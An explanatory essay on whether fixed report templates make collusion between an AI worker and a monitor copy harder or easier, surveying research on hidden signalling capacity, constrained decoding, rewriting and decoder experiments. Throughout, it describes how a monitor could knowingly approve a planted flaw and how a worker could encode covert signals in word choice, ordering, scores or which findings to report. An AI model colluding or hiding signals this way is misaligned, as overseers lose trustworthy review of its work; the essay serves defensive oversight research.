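# Do standardized, readable output formats make collusion between AI models harder or easier?

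## The question: models that check each other, and the format they report in

A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's output and reports problems to people. AI companies use monitors because their models now do more work than people have time to read. Monitoring fails if the monitor sides with the model it checks. Collusion here is covert cooperation between two or more models against the interests of the people who rely on them.

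One proposed safeguard is to make every model report in a standardized format, a fixed template that sets an output's fields, their order, and the values each may take. Supporters expect a template to leave less room for hidden signals. A model sends a hidden signal when it conveys information through a choice that doesn't affect the output's visible meaning or quality, such as which of two equally good words to use. Critics worry that a common template gives the models shared reference points that help them agree without communicating.

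### Why the monitor is often a copy

The research organisation GovAI, in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, describes how AI companies monitor the agents that do their internal work. An agent is a model that acts on a computer instead of only answering questions. After the agents act, monitors read the transcripts and flag anything suspicious for human reviewers to check. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published information about such monitoring.

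Other monitors approve or deny an action before it happens. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before it does anything outside it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies 7. Without the reviewer, a person would have faced 720 interruptions, too many to stay attentive. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a model working on a task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, so the decision is better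 left to a separate process with no other job.

The monitor does not have to be a copy of the model it checks, but companies have a reason to use one. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that models able to complete longer tasks were better at monitoring, and also better at completing a side task without the monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the gap in ability between the two seemed to predict how often the agent went unnoticed. A company that wants a monitor its best model cannot evade will therefore tend to use that same model, which is often the one doing the work. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer for Codex "is itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job.

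Some monitors are related to the model they watch but are not copies of it. When Anthropic reported in April 2026 on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, the main monitors of internal use ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Copies are separate running instances of one trained model, with the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves) and no shared memory. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) studies copies in this sense and describes the trade-off in using one as a monitor. Using a copy closes the gap in ability between the monitor and the model it watches, but the model is then reviewing itself and may cover up its own misbehaviour.

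### A worker, a copy and a verdict

Suppose a company asks a model, the worker, to correct how its billing software rounds refunds. The worker submits the changed code with a short report on what it did. A copy of the same model, the monitor, reads both and accepts or rejects the change, giving reasons. The monitor has no memory of the worker's session, so its only information about the work is the code and the report. An engineer reads the verdict and, if the monitor accepted the change, usually installs the code without studying it.

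Now suppose the worker has put a flaw into the code that lets some refunds skip approval. The monitor colludes if it recognises the flaw as misbehaviour and accepts the code anyway, but if it accepts because it overlooked the flaw, it has made a mistake. Rivera and colleagues define collusion the same way. The distinction greatly affects the numbers. On one set of test items, in which a model gave advice that would undermine safety research, models with no training in collusion approved 71–79% of the bad advice because the items were hard. The researchers therefore counted an approval on those items as collusion only when the monitor's reasoning had identified the sabotage.

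*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion more broadly, as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret when the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous. That second definition depends on a message, but Rivera and colleagues' monitor can collude without one, because it covers for the same misbehaviours that the worker's training instilled. Covert cooperation against the people who rely on the models is collusion whether or not the models exchange messages.

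A signal would matter in the refund example if the monitor were willing to cover for a deliberate flaw but could not tell it from an honest slip. The worker's report might then carry the missing information. Here is the report in free prose:

> I corrected the rounding in the refund calculation, which had been dropping fractions of a cent. The change touches only refunds.py. I added four tests, and they all pass. I have not tested currencies that have no cents, such as the yen.

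And here is the same report as a filled-in template:

| Field | Permitted values | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of change | correction, addition or removal | correction |
| Files changed | file names, in alphabetical order | refunds.py |
| Tests added | a whole number | 4 |
| Tests passing | all, some or none | all |
| Untested cases | items from a fixed list, in the list's order | currencies without cents |

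The worker could have written "fixed" for "corrected", or mentioned the tests before the file. An engineer would see no difference. But if the monitor took the early mention of the tests to mean "this flaw is deliberate, let it pass", the order of the sentences would be a hidden signal. The template removes both choices, but it also leaves out a useful detail, what the rounding mistake was. It doesn't restrict the code, which the monitor also reads, so the worker can still choose the variable names and the order of functions.

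Templates in actual use tend to be looser than this one. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* supplies a format for a model that reviews a proposed change to a program. Each finding has a title of at most 80 characters, a body, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a priority from 0 to 3, and the file and lines concerned. The overall verdict can only be "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". But the accompanying explanation and the bodies of the findings are free text of any length, and the confidence scores can have any number of decimal places. OpenAI adopted the format so that a program could post each comment beside the right lines of code, and the free text is harmless for that purpose.

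That format governs the monitor's verdict, while the refund report template governs what the worker writes. Both can matter, because a verdict, like a report, may pass from one model to another. For example, when the Codex reviewer denies an action, its rationale goes back to the agent that requested it.

A developer can also withhold the agent's report from the monitor. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's prose. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not talk the monitor into a bad decision, but this also prevents the agent from hiding signals there. The approach suits a yes-or-no ruling on a single command better than a review of a long piece of work, where the monitor may need to know what the agent was trying to do.

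### Readable, structured, standardized

People who recommend "clear formats" for AI output may mean any of three properties. An output is readable if a person can follow it, structured if it has fields, and standardized if every model uses the same fields in the same way. The prose report on the refunds is readable but has no structure. A line of codes such as "C; 17; 4; A; 2" could be standardized, but hardly anyone could read it. If a worker invents its own headings for each report, its reports are structured but not standardized.

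Readability alone does not protect against hidden signals. By definition, such a signal leaves the visible meaning intact, so an engineer can understand every word of the report and still miss it. Readability does protect against cruder methods, such as a message in cipher or an open request to the monitor to look away. Structure alone may make matters worse, since a worker that picks its own headings has more choices it could use to signal. Standardization could suppress signals by fixing the fields, their order and their values, but it could also help copies agree because they would all have the same format. A developer therefore cannot get the first effect without risking the second.

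### The two arguments

*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for a secure operating system for AI agents, contains a compact version of the case for formats. An agent can transmit information by selecting among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings, and the proposed remedies include fixed schemas, enumerated fields and templates. As an argument in steps:

1. A model can send a hidden signal only where it has a free choice between outputs that people would regard as equivalent.
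2. A standardized format removes such choices.
3. So a standardized format removes hidden signals.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a hidden signal. The second is only partly true, which weakens the conclusion. AgenticOS claims only to reduce hidden signaling, and it also lists channels outside the wording of a report, such as the time between an agent's requests or whether the agent makes a request at all. A template's capacity is the most information, in bits, that the choices it leaves open can carry.

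The case against begins from a difficulty that any pair of colluders faces. As Motwani and colleagues set it out, a sender and a receiver who want a hidden channel must settle on a set of possible messages, a rule for encoding them and a rule for decoding them, all without communicating. If what they both know already singles out one choice of each, they can start at once. If it does not, they may still converge through focal points, options that separate choosers pick because each expects the others to find them the obvious ones. Applied to templates, the argument runs:

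1. Copies that cannot talk to each other can collude only if they arrive separately at the same understanding, either of what a signal means or of which misbehaviour to let through.
2. Shared reference points make it easier to arrive there.
3. A standardized format supplies such points, because every copy sees the same fields, order and values.
4. So a standardized format makes it easier for copies to collude.

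In free prose, the worker might hide a signal almost anywhere, and the monitor would have to guess where to look. A template with five fields leaves fewer places to look. It is unclear how much this helps them collude, because copies have the same weights and so already share whatever those weights make obvious to them. If that is enough for them to agree on a place, the template adds little. Whether it is enough needs to be tested.

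Both arguments can be sound, because they concern different requirements. To collude by signal, the copies need enough freedom in what they write to send the signal, and they need to agree on what it means. A format can reduce that freedom while making agreement easier, and its net effect then depends on which of the two the copies lacked. If a template leaves no choices open, the copies can't use it to signal, even if they agree perfectly on what the signals mean. A loose template may leave more than enough freedom for a simple message, and its main effect could be to give both copies an obvious place to put it.

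The argument for standardized formats does not apply to collusion without signals, because there is no signal to remove. In Rivera and colleagues' experiments, the monitor reviewed responses that the researchers had prepared in advance, so no worker was present to send it anything. The specially trained monitors approved 91–92% of the misbehaving items across four kinds of misbehaviour. Before this training, the models missed 18% and 25%. These figures come from nine request layouts that the training had not included. The collusion learned in training therefore persisted under unfamiliar layouts, but this is little evidence about a strict template for the worker's report, which the experiments did not test.

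### The motive

Neither argument gives the copies a reason to collude. Motwani and colleagues describe one way a reason could arise. They split what the agents pursue, *J*, into a main goal *g* and the conditions attached to it *h*, so that *J* = *g* + *h*, and compare normal behaviour, open collusion and secret collusion. Suppose that collusion of either kind serves the main goal better:

*g*(secret) = *g*(open) > *g*(normal)

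and that the agents incur a penalty only if someone catches them, which happens when they collude openly:

*h*(secret) = *h*(normal) > *h*(open)

Adding the two lines shows that secret collusion scores higher than either alternative. The paper also ranks normal behaviour above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty outweighs the gain. Collusion doesn't require any intention to deceive. If training rewarded both the worker and the monitor whenever the company accepted a piece of work, both would score better if the monitor approved everything. The argument's weak point is its assumption that secret collusion is never caught. A format that made signals harder to send or easier to notice would undermine that assumption, but it wouldn't change the reward for colluding.

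There is little evidence on whether current models have such a motive. Rivera and colleagues deliberately trained their models to collude, so their results cannot show that collusion would arise naturally. Anthropic acknowledged that its extensive use of Claude models as graders and monitors in developing Mythos Preview could make collusion possible, but judged this unlikely. Its staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand, a substantial minority of them selected without relying on a model's scores, and saw no warning signs of deliberate tampering. The company also ran a few small tests in which a monitor might be inclined to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of the same model. It found nothing concerning, but another Claude model did most of the grading, and Anthropic thought the scenarios were probably not very realistic. The question here is therefore whether a common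 template would hinder or help copies of a model if they did have a reason to collude.

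## Counting the room a format leaves for hidden signals

Formats protect best against hidden signals when the task and the template together allow only one acceptable output, because the worker then has no choices it could use to signal. Most formats leave some choices open, and they offer less protection the more choices they leave.

### The surplus in ordinary prose

Prose can express one thing in many ways. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an essay on how a language model might hide information in its written reasoning, gives the example of a hungry person, who might say "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack". (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) Punctuation, word order and capitalization offer further choices. One commenter objected that such differences matter to people, who read a speaker's mood from them.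 This reduces the number of choices that could hide a signal, because readers would notice some of them, but plenty remain, such as "fixed" or "corrected" in the refund report.

Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, estimated the surplus in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They used a language model to calculate how predictable each clause was from the text before it in 20 stories that people had told aloud about events in their own lives. Less predictable clauses carry more bits. An average clause, about 45 characters long, carried about 40 bits. This fits Claude Shannon's classic estimate that a letter of printed English carries about 1 bit out of a possible 4.8. Calculations with language models have since confirmed that estimate, according to *Semantic Chunking and the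 Entropy of Natural Language* (2026).

Sivan and Tsodyks then repeated the calculation after giving the model a paraphrase of the same story. The paraphrase already supplied the meaning, so only the wording could still be unpredictable, but each clause carried about 20 bits. About half of the information was therefore in the wording.

Twenty bits per clause is a little over 2 bits per word. If we assume 2 bits per word, the wording of the 42-word free-prose refund report could carry about 84 bits. This estimate is probably too high, because technical reports are more formulaic than spoken stories. But even a quarter of it, 21 bits, would be enough to single out one message among two million.

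### From choices to bits

For a template, the calculation is simpler. Suppose that *M* different outputs would all be acceptable in a given case, and that the model is equally free to pick any of them. A reader who sees which one it picked can distinguish at most *M* messages. Since *k* bits distinguish 2^*k* messages, the choice can carry at most

capacity = log₂ *M* bits.

Each doubling of *M* adds one bit. If *M* is 1, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0.

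Suppose the monitor in the refund example finds three problems in the code and reports them to another copy. The template has a list of findings, each chosen from a fixed set, and one severity score from 1 to 5. It doesn't fix the order of the findings, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. The problems are moderately serious, and a fair reviewer could score them 3 or 4. So *M* = 6 × 2 = 12, and the capacity is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If the template also requires the findings to follow the order of the lines of code they concern, only the score is left to choose, so *M* = 2 and the capacity is 1 bit. The same review in 60 words of free prose would have a capacity of about 120 bits in its wording, again at 2 bits per word.

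Designers of secure systems for AI agents already use this calculation. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives it from the general theory of communication channels. Without noise, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs the system can reach, which a designer can count by listing them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to protecting secrets. In its design, one agent can read private data but has no internet access, while a second has internet access but no private data. The second agent sends the first a menu of *N* options, and the first replies only with its selection. That reply carries at most log₂ *N* bits, or 8 bits for a menu of 256, however much private data the first agent has read. Eisenach and colleagues have not yet built this part of their system.

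Their bound requires the receiving agent to understand the menu independently of the sender, and the same condition applies to templates. If the private data influenced the text of the options, that text counts separately, at its full length. A template field that accepts free text is therefore not a menu, even if its label is fixed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks fields by how much they limit the influence of an untrusted source. A yes-or-no field limits it to 1 bit, a field with a fixed list of values has a higher but definite limit, and free text has no definite limit.

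These security designs count every value that a field permits, whereas the 3.6 bits above count only the values that were correct in that case. The severity field permits five values, or about 2.3 bits, but only two of them were defensible. The smaller count is appropriate if someone checks the entry, and the larger count is safer if nobody does. The worker in the refund example added four tests. If it reported seven, that would be a false statement, not a hidden signal in the strict sense, and anyone who counted the tests would find out. If nobody counted them, the false number could convey information just as well as a choice between synonyms.

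### One permitted way of writing

The rule that put the findings in order is part of a canonical form, a single permitted way of writing given content. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. Two JSON files can hold the same data and still differ in spacing, field order, or whether a number appears as 4.50 or 4.5. Digital signatures fail if a single character changes, so the canonical form removes all optional spaces, sorts the fields by name and gives each number one spelling.

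If a program put the monitor's report into this form before another copy read it, any signal in the spacing or the order of the fields would disappear, but the order of the findings would remain. Rundgren and colleagues specify that the order of items in a list "MUST NOT be changed", which is sensible for a general-purpose rule because in many lists, such as the steps of a recipe, the order is part of the content. Their rule also preserves the wording of any text. Reducing the 12 acceptable reports to 2 requires the template to have its own rule for sorting findings, which its designer can add only after deciding that their order means nothing.

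Canonical forms can make a report harder to read. Rundgren and colleagues give the example of a postal address, whose fields come out on one line in the order address, city, name, state, zip. A template designer can avoid this by choosing an order people find easy to read, since any fixed order removes the same number of bits.

Cryptographers have taken the idea of a single permitted output furthest. In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) studied poker played over a network without a trusted dealer. The messages that keep the cards secret must contain random numbers, and two cheats can use those numbers to tell each other about their hands. Earlier work had proved that such hidden messages are undetectable once the visible ones contain a minimum of randomness, but Lepinski and colleagues showed that they can be prevented. In their protocol, the players settle all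 the random numbers before the deal, when nobody has a hand to signal about. After that, each move a player can make has exactly one message that the others will accept, and they stop playing if they receive anything else. Alwen, shelat and Visconti call this property "forced action" in *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model*.

This is the best theoretical support for the argument that formats help, because the guarantee does not depend on anyone noticing something suspicious. But the proof covers only finite games in which everyone sees every action, and it requires the players to exchange sealed physical envelopes during the preparation. It does not cover winks, coughs or the timing of messages. Alwen and colleagues add that a player can signal by quitting at a chosen moment. A model could do something similar by declining to finish a report.

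The protocol also leaves the game itself unchanged, so a player can still reveal something about their hand to a partner by choosing whether to bet. Lepinski and colleagues hold that a protocol should not prevent this, which it could do only by making the player's decisions.

### Expression and substance

Reports involve the same two kinds of choice. A rule can remove choices of expression, such as order, spelling and layout, without changing the content. Choices of substance affect the content itself, such as which of two sound plans to propose or which of two defensible scores to give. The rule "when in doubt, score 4" would remove the last free bit from the monitor's report, but it would also determine how severe the problems are rated when the monitor is unsure.

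A choice of substance changes what the report visibly says, so it is a borderline case of a hidden signal. It can still work as one, because an engineer who would accept either of two equally good plans has no reason to wonder why the worker proposed one rather than the other.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, analyses both kinds of choice for a system in which a small program rejects every message that breaks a fixed set of rules. The numbers of options multiply across choices, so their bits add up. Suppose an agent proposes an action in three fields that may come in any order, the format accepts two names for the same tool, and four different actions would serve the task equally well. The order can carry 2.6 bits, the name 1 bit and the action 2 bits, for a total of 5.6 bits. A canonical form removes the 3.6 bits from the order and the name, but further rules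 about layout do not reduce the 2 bits from the choice of action.

Tailor states this as a lower bound. Let *M* be the number of alternatives that differ in substance and that the rules all allow, with *M* at least 2. If the colluding models can use the choice among them to represent equally likely messages, and the receiver almost never misreads it, then

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *A*, *R*) ≥ log₂ *M*.

Here *S* is the information that the models want to share secretly, *Z* is the content that the sender selects, *A* is the information that the sender is allowed to pass on, and *R* is any random numbers that everyone can see. The left side is the number of bits about *S* that a reader gains from *Z* if the reader already knows *A* and *R*. If a format leaves the sender a choice among *M* valid alternatives, a capacity of log₂ *M* bits remains, however narrow the syntax. A choice among *M* options cannot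 carry more than that, so the count is exact, apart from occasional misreadings.

The bound assumes that the model can choose among the alternatives and that the receiver knows how to read the choice. A tie-break rule that selects among equally good outputs outside the model's control would remove that choice. Copies that have not agreed on a code may fail to use the available capacity, so log₂ *M* measures what a well-coordinated pair could send, which may be more than two copies will send.

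Tailor also proves that a sequence of messages can reveal at most the sum of what their content reveals and separate allowances for channels the rules do not close, such as timing and tool use. Small leaks can therefore add up. If each report leaves 1 bit open, 20 reports can carry 20 bits.

We don't know which kind of choice a model would use to hide signals. The essay on steganography predicts that hidden information will end up wherever a model has many likely ways to continue, because training penalizes departures from normal text least there. A commenter replied that models learn exact grammar early and firmly but learn concepts more slowly, so training would change a text's ideas more readily than its grammar. If that is right, a canonical form removes the choices a model is least likely to use for signalling. The essay's author thought only experiments could settle this.

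### Four tasks

How much freedom a format removes depends on how much of that freedom lay in expression. An arithmetic answer is the most favourable case. If a company asks a model for the total of last month's refunds, there is one correct sum, and a canonical form gives it one spelling, so *M* is 1 and the format removes all the freedom. This assumes that the company has defined the sum. If it has not said whether to include refunds still awaiting approval, two totals are defensible, and the choice between them can carry 1 bit. Tailor doubts that real systems often keep to tasks with a single valid output over many messages.

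A yes-or-no verdict can carry at most 1 bit. When the evidence clearly supports one answer, an honest verdict leaves no room for a hidden signal. In a borderline case, both answers are defensible, so a model can use the full bit to signal. A stricter format can't remove this bit, because a verdict needs at least two possible values.

Verdicts can also change when the evidence behind them stays the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times. Under neutral instructions, 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the researchers told it to look for results in favour, 90% did, although the estimates hardly changed. Mostly, the agent left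 out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict rather than loosening it. The experiment involved no signalling, and the biased verdicts may not have been as defensible as the neutral ones, but it shows that restricting the verdict to two words does not tie it to the evidence. A written rule would, such as "supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant", though whoever writes the rule decides what counts as support.

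A code review can carry hidden signals in its expression, such as the order of findings, and in its substance, such as confidence scores. Ten findings can be listed in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode almost 22 bits, but a sorting rule removes that choice without making the review less useful. Confidence scores are harder to deal with when they can have any number of decimal places, as in OpenAI's format for code review. If any score from 0.80 to 0.89 would be fair, two decimal places leave ten values, or 3.3 bits, and each further place adds another 3.3. A canonical form, which fixes one way to write each number, does not help because 0.8137 and 0.8138 are different numbers. Rounding to one decimal place helps because it leaves only 0.8 and 0.9, and no reader needs more precision than that.

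The reviewer also decides which findings to mention. If the code has five trivial flaws and a competent reviewer might report or skip each one, there are 2⁵ = 32 acceptable selections, or 5 bits. A rule to report everything would remove those 5 bits but bury the serious problems among the trivial ones. If each finding comes with a sentence of explanation, the wording of three sentences could carry about 60 bits at Sivan and Tsodyks's rate, more than everything else in the review combined. To keep the capacity low, a developer has to shorten or drop the explanations, which are often what the engineer needs most.

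The premise is weakest for a research plan. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and had each test the same six hypotheses independently. The agents chose different methods, all accepted in the field. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this spread came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most 0.25 points.

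Gao and Xiao call such a decision a fork, and one complete path through the forks a specification. In a second part of the work, other agents listed the forks in ten published studies, discarded the invalid options and calculated the result for every remaining combination. This produced 1,755 estimates, or about 176 per study. If each stood for an equally acceptable plan, the choice among 176 would carry about 7.5 bits. This figure is rough because some plans would look more natural than others. Each independent fork with two options doubles the number of plans, so ten such forks give 1,024 plans, or 10 bits.

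A template for research plans could have a field for each analytic choice, but its designer would have to know all the choices in advance. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents could clean and analyse the data however they chose but had to end with "supported" or "not supported". *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices the researchers identified in the agents' work did not fit their fixed list of categories. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. Most of this variety was legitimate, since 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. If only the final verdict goes to the next model, the format limits the signal to 1 bit. But the agents also produced a written report and code, and a model that reads those can see every choice behind the verdict.

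Even when the designer foresees a choice, a field for it only records what was chosen. A template with the entry "volume measured in: dollars or shares" leaves 1 bit open, just as prose would. Requiring dollars every time would remove that bit, but it would also settle a question on which sound analysts differ. Gao and Xiao warn against making analysts converge in this way, because readers would no longer see that the result depends on the choice.

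## Requested, enforced and rewritten formats compared

A template limits hidden signals only if something makes the output fit it. Developers use "standardizing" to mean asking the model to follow the template, rejecting any output that departs from it, or having another system rewrite the output before anyone reads it.

### Asking for a format

When a format is only requested, the model can still write anything. Suppose the company in the refund example tells the worker to fill in the five fields and trusts it to do so. A worker that wanted to signal could follow the template except in one place, where it might write "fixed" instead of the permitted "correction". If the monitor reads the report anyway, that departure is one more admissible output, which adds to the capacity.

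Models with nothing to hide also depart from templates. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described a template in the instructions to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and checked 3,997 of their outputs with a program. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% to 66.1% across the models. In about 60% of the failures, the model had wrapped its output in the marks that set off a block of code on a web page. Most readers would ignore those marks, but if they accept reports both with and without them, a model can use the choice to send 1 hidden bit per report.

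### Rejecting departures

A program can check each finished output and send back any that break the rules. Verma's program returned the error message and allowed up to three more attempts. With these retries, 948 of 973 runs got through all three stages of the task.

The model's provider can also prevent departures while the model is writing. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, describe how enforcement changes these probabilities. The system rules out every token that would break the format and scales up the others so that they again add to 1:

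*P*(token, enforced) = *P*(token) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the worker has reached the field for the type of change, and gives "correction" a probability of 60%, "addition" 20% and "fix" 20%. The template doesn't permit "fix", so *Z* is 0.8, and the other two rise to 75% and 25%. The worker can no longer write "fix", but it still favours "correction" over "addition" by three to one. Enforcement removes the forbidden options and leaves the model free to choose among the rest.

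Even a strict rule can leave many options. One of Verma's templates required an identifier of 3 to 31 characters that began with a lower-case letter. When asked for the identifier of a street address, a model wrote "888_7th_avenue", which failed because it began with a digit. Both "building_888_7th_avenue" and "address_888_7th_avenue" would have passed, and the instructions gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

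Providers are also unable to enforce some rules. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each support only part of the standard language for describing templates. Verma adds that this language cannot express rules that compare one field with another, such as a rule that the stated number of findings must match the number listed. Developers need a separate program to check such rules. The language probably cannot express the previous section's rule that findings follow the order of the code either, because that rule compares items in a list with one another.

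Enforcing a format does little to make the entries correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared three models with and without enforcement, and the accuracy of their entries changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. One model's share of valid outputs fell from 87% to 81% with enforcement, so a developer should check the format even when the provider claims to enforce it.

Several earlier studies had found that enforced formats make models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the comparisons in those studies used different prompts and different output formats. If the correct answer fits the template and the reasoning before it stays the same, ruling out other answers cannot lower the correct one's probability, because that probability is divided by *Z*, which is at most 1. In their tests on open models, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt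 and the expected format were the same. The argument fails if the template excludes the correct answer, as it would in the refund report if the fixed list of untested cases lacked the one that mattered. The main risk of a strict template is therefore that its designer left out the correct answer.

### Rewriting

With rewriting, a separate system restates the worker model's report, so it no longer matters whether the worker wrote "fixed" or "corrected". But a good rewriter preserves the meaning, so it also preserves any signal in the meaning, such as which of two sound plans the worker proposed.

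Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that rewriting was effective against every scheme for hiding messages that they tried, and *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) cites their work as evidence that rewriting can substantially restrict hidden communication. But *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found it "not fully effective". *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and more capable models and found that rewriting disrupted hidden communication but did not reliably prevent it. It also found that models differed widely in whether they could communicate this way at all.

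*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares a mild and a more aggressive rewriter on summaries of loan applications. Rewriting removed part of the signals in formatting and wording, but signals in the choice of content survived almost intact. The aggressive rewriter removed more, but it also damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries. In one, it reported annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses.

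Such damage can bias decisions. Anwar and colleagues had a separate model decide on loans from summaries that contained no hidden signals. After aggressive rewriting of the summaries, the model accepted 74% of the applications it should have accepted, up from 71%, but rejected only 59% of those it should have rejected, down from 67%. Vague wording had replaced the figures that counted against the applicants. If a rewriter blurred the worker's report in the same way, the monitor might approve flawed code more often, even without collusion.

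Rewriting only suspicious texts alters fewer innocent ones but can let most hidden messages through. Dimgba and Williams tested this with 104 hidden messages. When they rewrote every text, the receiver failed to recover the full message in 103 cases. When they rewrote only the texts flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms, the receiver failed in one case. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but led them to alter 35 of 104 innocent texts. They also point out that a receiver that can't recover a full message may still learn something from part of it.

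The rewriter needs to be trustworthy because it chooses its own wording. If the company used another copy of the worker, that copy could add signals as well as remove them. Rewriters can also pass on traits unintentionally. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase unrelated text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for the animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The effect came from training, so it doesn't show that a monitor would pick up anything from reading a single report. But it does show that an accurate paraphrase can pass on a preference that has nothing to do with its content, which is a reason to choose a rewriter unrelated to both the worker and the monitor.

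### Tailor's comparison

Tailor compared fixed schemas, rewriting and several other treatments. The experiments used small open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, both alone and mixed. The tasks came from six families: group decisions, negotiation, planning, summarization, tool use, and one the paper calls only "TEPS".

In each test there was a hidden state, a secret value that the messages might give away. Tailor trained a decoder, a program that tries to work out the hidden state from the messages, and measured how much better it did than guessing:

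advantage = *P*(decoder is right) − *P*(most common state).

If there were four equally likely states, for example, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a decoder that was right 56.5% of the time would have an advantage of 0.315. These are the average results:

| Treatment of messages | Decoder advantage | Task utility | Exact success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free messages) | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.625 |
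| Rewriting | 0.241 | 0.704 | 0.597 |
| Sanitizing | 0.181 | 0.800 | 0.748 |
| Overseer | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| Fixed schema | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.833 |

Rewriting removed about a quarter of the decoder's advantage, and sanitizing removed a little over two fifths. Sanitizing usually means stripping out or normalizing features that could carry a signal, such as invisible characters. The overseer blocked messages according to fixed rules. With a fixed schema, the decoder did no better than guessing, and the models did their tasks better than in any other condition.

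Part of the gain in utility comes from Tailor's measure, which rewards correct structure as well as completing the task. But exact success also rose, from 0.625 to 0.833. Small models often make formatting mistakes, and a schema may have prevented some of them.

Rewriting did much worse here than in Dimgba and Williams's test, where it stopped nearly every message. Their messages were hidden in the wording, and a single wrong bit counted as a failure for the receiver. Tailor's tasks also allowed choices of substance, which a rewriter is supposed to preserve. The rewriter's quality could also matter, but Tailor doesn't describe how the rewriter worked, so the 0.241 is weak evidence about what a good one could do.

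### Differences between tasks

The decoder's advantage varied greatly between task families. It was 0.024 for summarization, 0.036 for group decisions, 0.131 for tool use, 0.256 for TEPS, and 0.345 for both planning and negotiation.

Tailor attributes the differences to how many acceptable alternatives each family offers. A planner can usually choose among several sound plans, and a negotiator among several reasonable offers, but two good summaries of one text should make the same main points. This explanation fits Tailor's lower bound from the previous section, but it remains untested because Tailor doesn't report how many alternatives each family offered. It also fits the tool-use results poorly. Tailor describes tool use as a family with many choices, but the decoder's advantage there was well below that for planning.

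It is also unclear which treatment these figures describe. Their average, about 0.19, matches neither the free messages nor the fixed schema in the table. If they come from Tailor's full system, which adds further checks to a schema, then messages in planning and negotiation tasks leaked a good deal under rules stricter than a schema alone, and the schema's average of zero would be a poor guide to leakage in those tasks.

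### Why zero recovered is not zero capacity

An advantage of zero means that one decoder, trained on a limited number of messages, guessed no better than chance. A receiver can still learn something without improving its best guess. Suppose a quarter of the flaws in the worker's code are deliberate, and the share is 40% after one form of report and 10% after another, equally common form. "Honest slip" is the best guess in both cases, so the decoder's advantage is zero. Yet the monitor gains about 0.09 bits of information from the report, and a monitor willing to take risks might act on it.

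Tailor's results show a similar gap between the decoder's advantage and the estimated information in the messages. In the strictest tests, the highest advantage was 0.0000, but the highest information estimate was 0.0636 bits. That may be only noise, since estimates from small samples tend to come out above zero. In a separate test, a search program adapted its signals to the defences. The decoder's advantage reached only 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits, as much as a free choice among six options can carry. Tailor therefore treats a low advantage as evidence of safety, not proof.

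Small leaks are also hard to rule out, because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage. Finding a leak half as large takes about four times as many messages. The decoder may also be worse at reading a code than the monitor would be, because it had to learn any code from examples, whereas a monitor that is a copy of the sender might understand some choices from the start.

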